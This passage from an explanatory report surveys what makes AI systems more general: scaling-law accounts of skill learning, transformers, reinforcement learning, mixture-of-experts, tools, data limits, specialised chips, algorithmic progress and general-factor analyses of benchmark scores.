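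In the same study, a task that combined two others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals, mostly appeared after its parts. The original account doesn't easily explain this order because it treats skills as independent. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) revise the account so that a skill's priority is how often the model uses it, divided by how hard it is to learn given the skills already in place. For example, *x*<sup>8</sup> is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because squaring three times gives the answer. Suppose 10% of examples require skill A, which has a difficulty of 5, and 4% require skill B, which has a difficulty of 1 because the network has already learned its parts. Their priorities are 0.02 and 0.04, so the network learns B first even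 though A is useful more often. The revised account did well on parity tasks and on a small transformer that turned numerals into words, but Minniti and colleagues haven't tested it on natural language.

Several results suggest that scaling laws can arise even when the data has no power-law distribution of common and rare skills. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 randomly linked points. The walks had no such distribution, but the models' error still fell as a power of model size and of the amount of data. So a power law in a language model's error is, on its own, little evidence that the model learns skills in order of how often they are needed.

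*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a different explanation. A layer with 1,000 units has room for 1,000 features that don't overlap, or for far more if they overlap slightly. Language models appear to let features overlap, which means they represent rare features badly instead of leaving them out. When many features share a layer in this way, the error from overlap is roughly inversely proportional to the layer's width, over a wide range of feature frequencies. A larger model would then gain breadth because its skills interfere less with each other, not because it adds missing ones.

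There are also doubts that a network learns each skill either completely or not at all. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original account predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps. Michaud and colleagues themselves said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. There is much better support for the claim that models tend to learn common and simple skills before rare and complex ones, and this is enough to explain why larger models have a broader range of skills.

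### The transformer and learning from the prompt

More text and more parameters let a model do more kinds of tasks only if its algorithm can use them. Before 2017, most neural networks for language read a text one word at a time and carried forward a summary of fixed size. They couldn't begin a step until the previous one was finished, and they tended to lose details from early in the text.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani and colleagues at Google, replaced this process with the transformer. Each layer computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens it has access to and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of their values. In "the cup fell off the shelf because it was wet", the token "it" might give a weight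 of 0.6 to "shelf" and 0.3 to "cup", and so receive information about both.

During training, a transformer can process every position in a text at once, so developers could train larger models on much more text. Little in its layers is specific to language, so researchers soon used transformers for images, sound and protein sequences by cutting each into tokens. This made it practical for one model to handle several kinds of data. However, the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the text's length.

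A large enough transformer can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed this with GPT-3. If the prompt contains a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model continues with the French for that word, without any change to its parameters. When adding two three-digit numbers, GPT-3 was right 34% of the time with no examples and 80% with several.

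Before models could learn from examples in the prompt, adapting one to a new task usually meant collecting labelled data and training it again. Prompting reduced that work to typing a few lines, which made models much more adaptable. However, the model loses what it has learned when the prompt is gone, and the examples often seem to indicate which existing skill to use more than they teach a new one. For instance, GPT-3 had certainly been trained on text containing addition before it was given examples of addition in a prompt.

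### Instructions, checkable answers and longer reasoning

A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its data. *Instruction training* continues the training on requests paired with suitable responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei and colleagues at Google rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions and trained a model with 137 billion parameters on them, leaving out whole categories of task. The model improved on the omitted categories, so it had learned something about following instructions in general. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at them. The researchers suggested that the training tasks might have used up the smaller models' capacity, which would be another case of interference that lessens as models get larger.

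Instruction training mostly makes existing skills available to people who can't write a clever prompt. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a skill beyond the examples people have written. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, and two of eight are right, the average score is 0.25. A common method then raises the probability of each right answer in proportion to 0.75 and lowers that of each wrong answer in proportion to 0.25, which are their distances from the average. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

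This training therefore works best on tasks that a program can check and that the model can already sometimes do. Mathematics with known answers and computer code with tests are suitable, while advice to a grieving friend is not. Researchers disagree about whether the training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. That result applies to the models and training runs of the time, and longer training on more varied problems could change it. Even if training only improves reliability, it widens the range of tasks people can hand over, because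 a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is of little practical use unless someone can pick out the right attempt.

Reinforcement learning also made longer reasoning more useful. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer carry out longer calculations. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Such a model can use 200 tokens on an easy question and 50,000 on a hard one, and it has room to notice a mistake and try another approach. This lets it do longer tasks with no added parameters, though every extra token takes time and energy.

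### Routing among experts

One possible remedy for interference is to reserve some parameters for certain inputs. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers each contain a small router and a set of subnetworks called experts. For each token, the router scores the experts and runs only those with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Its developers could therefore give it room for many more skills without a proportional increase in computation per token.

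Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of routing as a concession that uniform sharing doesn't work, and argue that models with routing perform best through "internal specialization". They conclude that a single system that handles both protein folding and laundry will not match a specialist at protein folding unless it recreates that specialist internally.

The name "expert" makes this argument look stronger than it is. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) found no obvious link between a text's topic, such as biology or philosophy, and the experts that processed it. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff et al., 2024) did find clear specialisation by type of text in its own model, so specialisation depends on the model and how its developers trained it. In both models, the experts are parts of one system. They share the attention layers, train together and exchange results at every layer, and none could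 answer a question alone. Routing is good evidence that some separation helps when resources are limited, but poor evidence that a developer would do better to train a separate model for each subject, since most transfer can take place in the shared parts.

### Calling tools

A model can also leave part of a task to another program. It writes a request, such as a search query or a few lines of code, in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. With a calculator, for example, a model can multiply two 20-digit numbers by copying them correctly into a request.

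Some tools, such as a chess engine or a weather service, give a model a single ability. Running code gives it many more, because the model can write a new program for each task. If a shop owner asks which products sell best on rainy Saturdays, there may be no existing tool that can answer, but a short program that combines sales records with weather data will. Code also provides speed and exactness that the model lacks. But the programs a model writes have the same computational limits as any others.

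### One general system or a team of specialists?

A language model that sends chess positions to Stockfish is like a beginner who copies the engine's moves from a phone. Whether routing and tools produce generality therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. The definition of generality doesn't restrict what the parts can be, but if Stockfish is one of them, its memory and computation count among the system's resources too.

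Systems that contain specialists differ in how they handle a task that has no specialist of its own. A switchboard that connects 1,000 narrow programs and recognises requests by keywords can do 1,000 tasks, but it fails on any other, including a request that needs three of the programs in an order nobody planned. A model can deal with many tasks that no one prepared it for if it can break up an unfamiliar request, choose suitable tools, detect an implausible result and write whatever code is missing. Both systems contain specialists, but the second also has a general part that selects and combines them.

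Removing a system's specialists shows how much of its breadth depends on them. If a system loses only chess without its chess engine, the engine extended a system that was already broad. If it loses most of its range without a few tools, most of its breadth was in the tools. The switchboard, which only passes tasks to specialists, loses all of its range. The test also works for people, who keep most of their range without a calculator but much less without the help of everyone around them.

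The general part of the system has to recognize when to use the specialists, but it doesn't have to be better than they are at their own tasks. A model may do a calculation itself and get it wrong when a calculator is available, or rely on a search result that is out of date. Adding a tool therefore widens a system's range only as far as the model learns when to call it and how to check its output.

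### Skills that leave few records

In the skills-by-need account, a model can learn a skill only if its data contain enough examples, and people record some skills far more fully than others. Published text contains plenty of finished explanations, arguments and computer code, but much less about how tightly to grip a wet glass, what a worn bearing sounds like, or which of a company's written rules its staff ignore. Even well-recorded work often appears only in its final form. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, which would show a learner how to recover from a mistake.

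Languages differ just as much. In the collection of web text that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English. Training on the same text again helps for a while. Longpre and colleagues model the value of repetition by counting *D* training tokens, drawn from only *U* different ones, as

*U* [1 + (1 − e<sup>−λ(*D*/*U* − 1)</sup>) / λ]

when *D* is larger than *U*. The constant λ controls how quickly repetition loses its value. However large *D* becomes, the total never exceeds *U*(1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for example, endless repetition would be worth at most three times the original text.

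Repetition is even less useful for skills that the text hardly contains. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains, in terms of the skills account, that further passes over the same text do not create new rare skills. The number of skills depends jointly on the model's size and on how much distinct text it has seen, so a larger model gains little breadth if the variety of its data stays the same. If a model had seen plenty of football reports but no repair manuals, a billion more pages of football reports would broaden its abilities less than a much smaller collection of repair manuals.

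### Synthetic data and simulated environments

When there are too few recorded examples, a program can sometimes generate more. Arithmetic is the easiest case, because a few lines of code can produce millions of sums with correct answers. A model can also write exercises, translations or worked solutions for another model, and a checker can remove the bad ones.

Minniti and colleagues trained a transformer on the English names of 300 numbers. It made many mistakes on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, because the examples contained little evidence of how to handle them. The researchers then wrote a short program for naming numbers and built a network with the same structure as the program. They trained the transformer to imitate that network's internal steps as well as to name the numbers, and accuracy on the numbers with zeros rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. The missing information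 came from people who already knew the rule, so this remedy works only for skills that somebody can write down.

Training on text that a model generates without such a check is riskier. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the output of the one before, and rare content disappeared first. A model trained on few examples of a skill tends to produce even fewer, so later models lose breadth before their average quality falls. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add generated text to it. That prevents the loss of rare skills but doesn't supply skills that were missing from the start.

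Simulated environments can supply the failed attempts and recoveries that published text leaves out, because their rules determine what happens after each action. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. Language models can practise in a similar way on copies of websites or in software projects where tests show whether a change works.

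Physical skills are harder to simulate. In 2018, OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand's fingers, then used it to control a real hand. The researchers couldn't measure every detail of the real hand, so they randomly varied the friction, weights and sizes in the simulation. The network had to work across all these variations, and the real hand was close enough to one of them for the training to carry over. With this method, someone has to choose what to vary, and build a simulator and a scoring rule for each kind of task. A robot trained only on simulated dry blocks can't be expected to grip a wet glass well.

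## Chips, data centres and the joint growth of the four inputs

Larger models, more text, longer reasoning and practice in simulators all take more arithmetic, so the cost of arithmetic partly determines how general a system developers can afford to build. Chip designers have made arithmetic much cheaper by building processors that perform fewer kinds of operation.

### The energy cost of flexibility

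A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program. For each step, it must fetch and decode an instruction, find the numbers it needs and predict which instruction comes next. This all takes energy beyond the calculation itself. A graphics processing unit (GPU) spreads that overhead by applying one instruction to many numbers at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) does little except multiply matrices, which involves multiplying long lists of numbers in pairs and adding the results. These operations make up most of the computation in a neural network.

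*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the three kinds of chip in Google's data centres. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule.

| Chip | Peak operations per second | Power when busy | Peak operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell CPU | 2.6 trillion (8-bit) | 145 W | 18 billion |
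| Nvidia K80 GPU | 2.8 trillion (floating-point) | 98 W | 29 billion |
| Google TPU | 92 trillion (8-bit) | 40 W | 2,300 billion |

These figures overstate the TPU's advantage, because 8-bit arithmetic takes less energy than floating-point arithmetic and chips rarely run at their peak. TPU servers running the networks Google used did 17 to 34 times as much work per joule as the CPU servers and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU servers, counting the power of the whole server. The comparison comes from the TPU's own designers, but the gap is large enough to remain even if they considerably favoured their own chip.

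The TPU has 65,536 small multiplying units in a square grid, and control circuits take up only 2% of its area. Each unit passes numbers straight to its neighbour. This avoids reading them again from a large memory, which takes much more energy than the arithmetic.

Google's TPU is specialised for matrix multiplication, but Google used it for search ranking, translation, image recognition and AlphaGo. A network's skills are in its parameters, and the multiplication is the same whatever the parameters encode. A chip specialised for one operation can therefore run a very general model.

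GPUs have since gained their own matrix units, so newer specialised chips have a smaller advantage over them. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) reported that the company's new chip for running language models did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as recent Nvidia systems. OpenAI ran these tests itself and used each chip's rated power rather than its measured power.

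Designers can go further and build a single model into the chip. The startup Taalas's HC1 has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fixed in the silicon. Taalas says it produces over 17,000 tokens per second per user. It uses about a tenth as much power as a rival chip from Cerebras, according to CNX Software's 2026 article on the HC1. The HC1 can't run any other model, but users can change the length of text it handles and add small sets of extra parameters. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls it a technology demonstrator. A Taalas contractor writes in *Taalas HC1* that compressing each parameter to 3 to 6 bits clearly made the model worse.

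*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes another such design, with a 120-billion-parameter model built into the wiring. A general model fixed in silicon keeps its range of skills but loses most of its adaptability. The paper puts the hardware's output at 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times that of a GPU, and the one-off design and tooling cost would be about $184 million. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the GPU in this comparison uses about 80 cents' worth of electricity per million tokens, so the new hardware would have to generate some 230 trillion tokens before the saving on electricity covered the $184 million. That would take one machine 29 years at full speed, or 29 machines one year. The hardware would also save on GPUs, so it could break even sooner, but only a model that very many people still want after a year or more could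 justify the expense.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, explains that for decades there was little reason to build specialised chips, because general-purpose processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook them. Suppose a specialised chip is ten times as fast as a CPU. If CPUs double in speed every two years, they catch up in less than seven years, but if they improve by 8% a year, they take about thirty.

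Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that this slowdown reinforces itself. Users with large, profitable workloads move to specialised chips. That leaves fewer customers to pay for better CPUs, so CPUs improve even more slowly and more users leave. Tasks that are too rare or too irregular to justify their own chip keep running on the slowly improving CPUs.

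The choice of chip also affects which algorithms look good. Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the late 1980s, but CPUs were bad at the large matrix multiplications that these networks need. The networks became successful only after researchers started using GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

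Chips designed for methods that have already succeeded can make it harder for other methods to compete. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative to today's usual way of generating text, now that designers tune chips to transformers. Researchers also have some influence over which hardware gets made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which also creates a market for it.

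Hooker admits that it is hard to check how a losing idea would have done on different hardware, but there is some evidence in the transformer's case. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, by counting the operations each needed to reach the same error. Transformers needed several times fewer. This count doesn't depend on how fast a chip performs the operations, so transformers did not succeed only because they suited GPUs. Luck may still have helped indirectly, because researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and have published very little on enlarging LSTMs.

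### Memory, links and power

A fast chip is useless while it waits for numbers. Its speed on a given network is at most the smaller of two quantities:

speed ≤ min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A chip's speed also depends on memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, and on how many operations the chip performs on each byte. Google's TPU needed about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps per byte of parameters to reach its peak. One of Google's most important networks performed only 200, which limited it to about 15% of the peak, and in practice it reached 13%. When Jouppi and colleagues modelled changes to the TPU, quadrupling the memory bandwidth tripled average performance, while a faster clock made almost no difference.

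Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can generate text. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to read the parameters from memory again for every new token. If a model has 8 billion parameters of one byte each and the memory delivers a trillion bytes per second, a single user gets at most 125 tokens per second. Companies compensate by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user.

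The largest models do not fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would need nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training uses many more, because groups of chips work on different examples at the same time. The groups must combine their adjustments before the next step, so a slow link can keep thousands of chips waiting. Software assigns parts of the work to each chip and overlaps communication with arithmetic where possible. The program FlashAttention saves time and energy by moving less data, without reducing the number of operations.

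For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and fitted growth rates to those that were among the ten fastest when they opened. They assume that training runs achieve about 40% of the chips' theoretical speed.

| | Growth per year, 2019–2025 | Summit, June 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading system in 2030, if the trends continue |
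|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 2.5× | 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Chips | 1.6× | 28,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0× | 13 MW | 300 MW | 9,000 MW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | $200 million | $7 billion | $200 billion |

The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the rates are approximate. Operations per joule improved by a factor of only 1.34 a year, so most of the growth came from using more electricity and spending more money. The computation in the largest training runs grew faster still, by a factor of about 4.2 a year, partly because the runs lasted longer.

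Better models attracted users and investors, whose money paid for larger machines to train still better models. The share of the dataset's computing power owned by companies rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

### What ten times the computation buys

Scaling laws show how far extra computation can replace extra data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to more than 400 language models:

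L = E + A/*N*<sup>α</sup> + B/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are avoidable error, one from the model's finite size and the other from finite data. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations.

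Hoffmann's team concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. This corrected a law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020, according to which developers should enlarge models while adding relatively little text. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to small test models, an incomplete parameter count and an unsuitable training schedule. Hoffmann's constants also needed correcting, and in 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data taken from the original graphs and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

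Under the refitted formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of Hoffmann's largest, has an avoidable error of 0.157. Of this, about 0.081 comes from the parameters and 0.075 from the data (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). With ten times the computation and enough text, a developer can multiply both parameters and tokens by √10, or about 3.2. If she has no more text, she can only make the model ten times larger.

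| Training compute | Avoidable error if parameters and data both grow | If only parameters grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10× | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000× | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 |

The first tenfold increase in computation reduces the error nearly as much without new text as with it. After that, the data term dominates, and no amount of computation can bring the error below 0.075. Each token the larger model generates also takes ten times as much arithmetic as before, instead of 3.2 times. She could train on the same text again, but further repetition soon adds little.

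Real budgets differ from this example in several ways. In the formula's simplest form, avoidable error falls as a power of computation. Gundlach and colleagues give an exponent of 0.154 for Hoffmann's models but found only 0.093 for their own, which used different text and split it into tokens differently. Ten times the computation removes 30% of the avoidable error with the first exponent and 19% with the second. Developers also train models on far more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, put the excess at up to 100 times for leading models. Mixture-of-experts models worsen the shortage of text, according to the slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), because the data they need grows with their total parameters, not just those used for each token.

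### Lower error is not the same as wider range

*L* is an average over the text the developer chooses for testing. A model can lower it just by predicting common kinds of text slightly better, while rare skills hardly affect it, as in the account of skills by need.

Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Patel and Han trained small models on public collections of text from different years and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The questions were in ordinary English prose, so what a model learned from patents or code probably helped very little. Patel and Han point out that the Pile might do better with larger models.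 But anyone judging by these scores alone would have chosen the narrower collection, and could not have seen what the models trained on it were unable to do.

A developer who wants a wider range therefore has to aim for it. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how laboratories that have used most of the open web now find or generate large amounts of data for one narrow area at a time, such as a programming language or a specific area of medicine or finance. Adding this data may barely change the average error.

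### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computation it saves. If a new method matches the old method's performance with a fifth of the training compute, the gain is fivefold. In the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published models and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about two-thirds a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this and later estimates and offers a much higher guess for the rate of progress.

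| Source | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Published models, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.1× | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets, plus published estimates |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | New training runs with the methods and data of 2019 and 2025 |
| Epoch AI | About 10× (2× to 50×) | The author's judgement, including training after the first stage |

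Some of the disagreement comes from poor data. Companies seldom publish their training compute, and a few odd pairs of models can distort a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a 244-million-fold gain per year. Another problem is that the statistical methods often assume all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting this could make Ho's estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

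Other estimates differ because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three that seem to agree that costs halve every six to eight months, and shows that two are about training a model and the third is about running one. Estimates also depend on which computation is counted. A small model can learn from a large one's output with little computation, and if nobody counts the computation that went into the large model, the saving looks like the result of a better algorithm.

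Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han tested this by combining each year's training methods with each year's data. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which is tiny by current standards, moving from 2019 to 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, and moving from 2019 to 2025 methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

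Their own figures suggest that the gains from data and methods overlap more when measured in computation. If the gains multiplied, the two together would save a factor of 44. But they measured a combined rate of 1.57 times a year, which comes to only about 15 times over six years. At that rate, someone who already had the 2025 data would gain a factor of about 1.25 from the newer methods, not 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among the methods themselves. The improvements they tested saved a factor of 7.9 together, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7.

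### Gains that appear only at large scale

Individual inventions also don't add up to the total gain in training efficiency. Ho's estimate implies that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested or looked up the main improvements at small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on how much computation a developer uses. In experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed by a factor of 10 at some scale, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With 100,000 times as much compute, the factor is 320, even if nobody has invented anything else.

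Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the largest budgets of 2023 and got a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better ratio of parameters to data a factor of 3.7, and everything else together a factor of about 2.6. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a budget a small research group could afford, the total gain would be only about 20-fold.

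The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the budgets in question. A small error in the slope would greatly change the estimate of 352, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is fairly good, but the size of the gain at the largest scale is uncertain.

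If the gain does grow, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which amounts to no progress relative to them.

Credit also becomes impossible to divide between algorithms and hardware. The extra chips would have helped much less without the transformer, which would have looked like a modest improvement without the extra chips. Data and infrastructure are also interdependent with these inputs. A larger model needs more text to be worth training, and Patel and Han think the main value of newer training methods was to make large budgets usable by preventing failures that ruin long runs on many chips. Any percentage assigned to an input would depend on the order in which the inputs were added.

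### Which input is scarcest now?

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main obstacle to larger machines. Chip production and investment could plausibly keep up until 2030, but the 9,000 megawatts such a machine would need is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies can reduce the power needed at each site by spreading a training run over several, but this requires fast links between them.

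Other evidence suggests that data matters. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Patel and Han warn that developers can filter the same web pages only so many times, but they did not test whether synthetic text can replace web text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that a data shortage would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

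The input that limits capability is probably different from the one that limits generality. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, developers can use more computation to give a model more practice, so chips and power are likely to be the limit. For work that leaves few records and has no automatic check, a larger data centre would mostly improve skills the model already has. Data therefore looks like the tighter limit on generality, although nobody has measured this directly.

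### Must the growth continue?

Under a power law, each halving of the avoidable error multiplies the computation needed by the same factor. That factor is about 90 with an exponent of 0.154 and about 1,700 with an exponent of 0.093. At the recent growth rate of 4.2 times a year, computation would take roughly three years to grow that much in the first case and five in the second.

Growth at this pace cannot last. If the power of the leading machine kept doubling every year from 300 megawatts, then before 2040 a single machine would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. More efficient chips can delay this limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes a minimum of about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and Perrier uses this physical minimum to derive lower bounds on the power that an intelligent system needs. The TPU used more than a hundred million times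 that minimum per operation. One operation erases many bits, so the true margin is smaller, but it is still large. However, efficiency improves 1.34 times a year, so a tenfold improvement takes almost eight years.

If computation stopped growing, existing systems could still perform the same range of tasks. Developers could still make them cheaper, connect them to more tools and collect data for neglected tasks. But they would miss the gains that appear only at larger scale, and they would find it harder to discover better methods, since a method that is mediocre in small tests may be excellent in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

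AI systems that do research might make up for this by finding better algorithms without larger machines. In the models that Epoch AI reviews, such progress speeds itself up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Only some estimates meet this condition, and most may be too high because they attribute to researchers gains that may have come from larger budgets. The reviewer considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he did before the review, but does not rule it out.

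## How broad today's AI systems are, and how they compare with specialised ones

### One factor behind many scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. When Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so models rank similarly even on dissimilar tests. In animals, the average correlation between tests was 0.185.

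Researchers have looked for a general factor in these scores by treating each model as a test-taker. Early results disagreed. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a very strong general factor in a much larger sample. Three studies from 2026 also found one dominant factor: Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*

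| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (of the variance the tasks share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The methods differ, so small gaps between the percentages mean little. But most of the figures are above the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people.

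Zhu used a leaderboard from 6 July 2026, run by the company Artificial Analysis. Of its 548 entries, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, which included scientific knowledge, coding, following instructions and professional work. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each would account for one unit of variance out of twelve. The first component accounted for 9.53 units and the second for 0.91, which is less than the 1.57 that a second component can reach by chance in random data of the same size.

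A single average of scores also predicts results on other benchmarks well. Zhu predicted each of four benchmarks based on professional work or multi-step tool use from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. The average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

Epoch AI relies on the agreement between benchmarks for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. It chooses the values that make this formula fit the actual scores best:

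expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points above it should score 73% if α is 0.1 and 95% if α is 0.3. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra puts the model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. The index can't show how broad this gain was because it gives each model only one number.

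The index assumes a single scale, so its fit to the benchmarks is weak evidence for a general factor. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI tested for further components and found a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at tasks that require many actions but bad at vision and possibly mathematics.

### Why scores rise together

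As with the ten computers running one chess program, a general factor doesn't show the range of tasks a test-taker can perform. The correlations behind it can have several causes, some of which have little to do with generality.

Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI notes that this raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. If release date explained half the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connected them, their correlation would still be 0.5.

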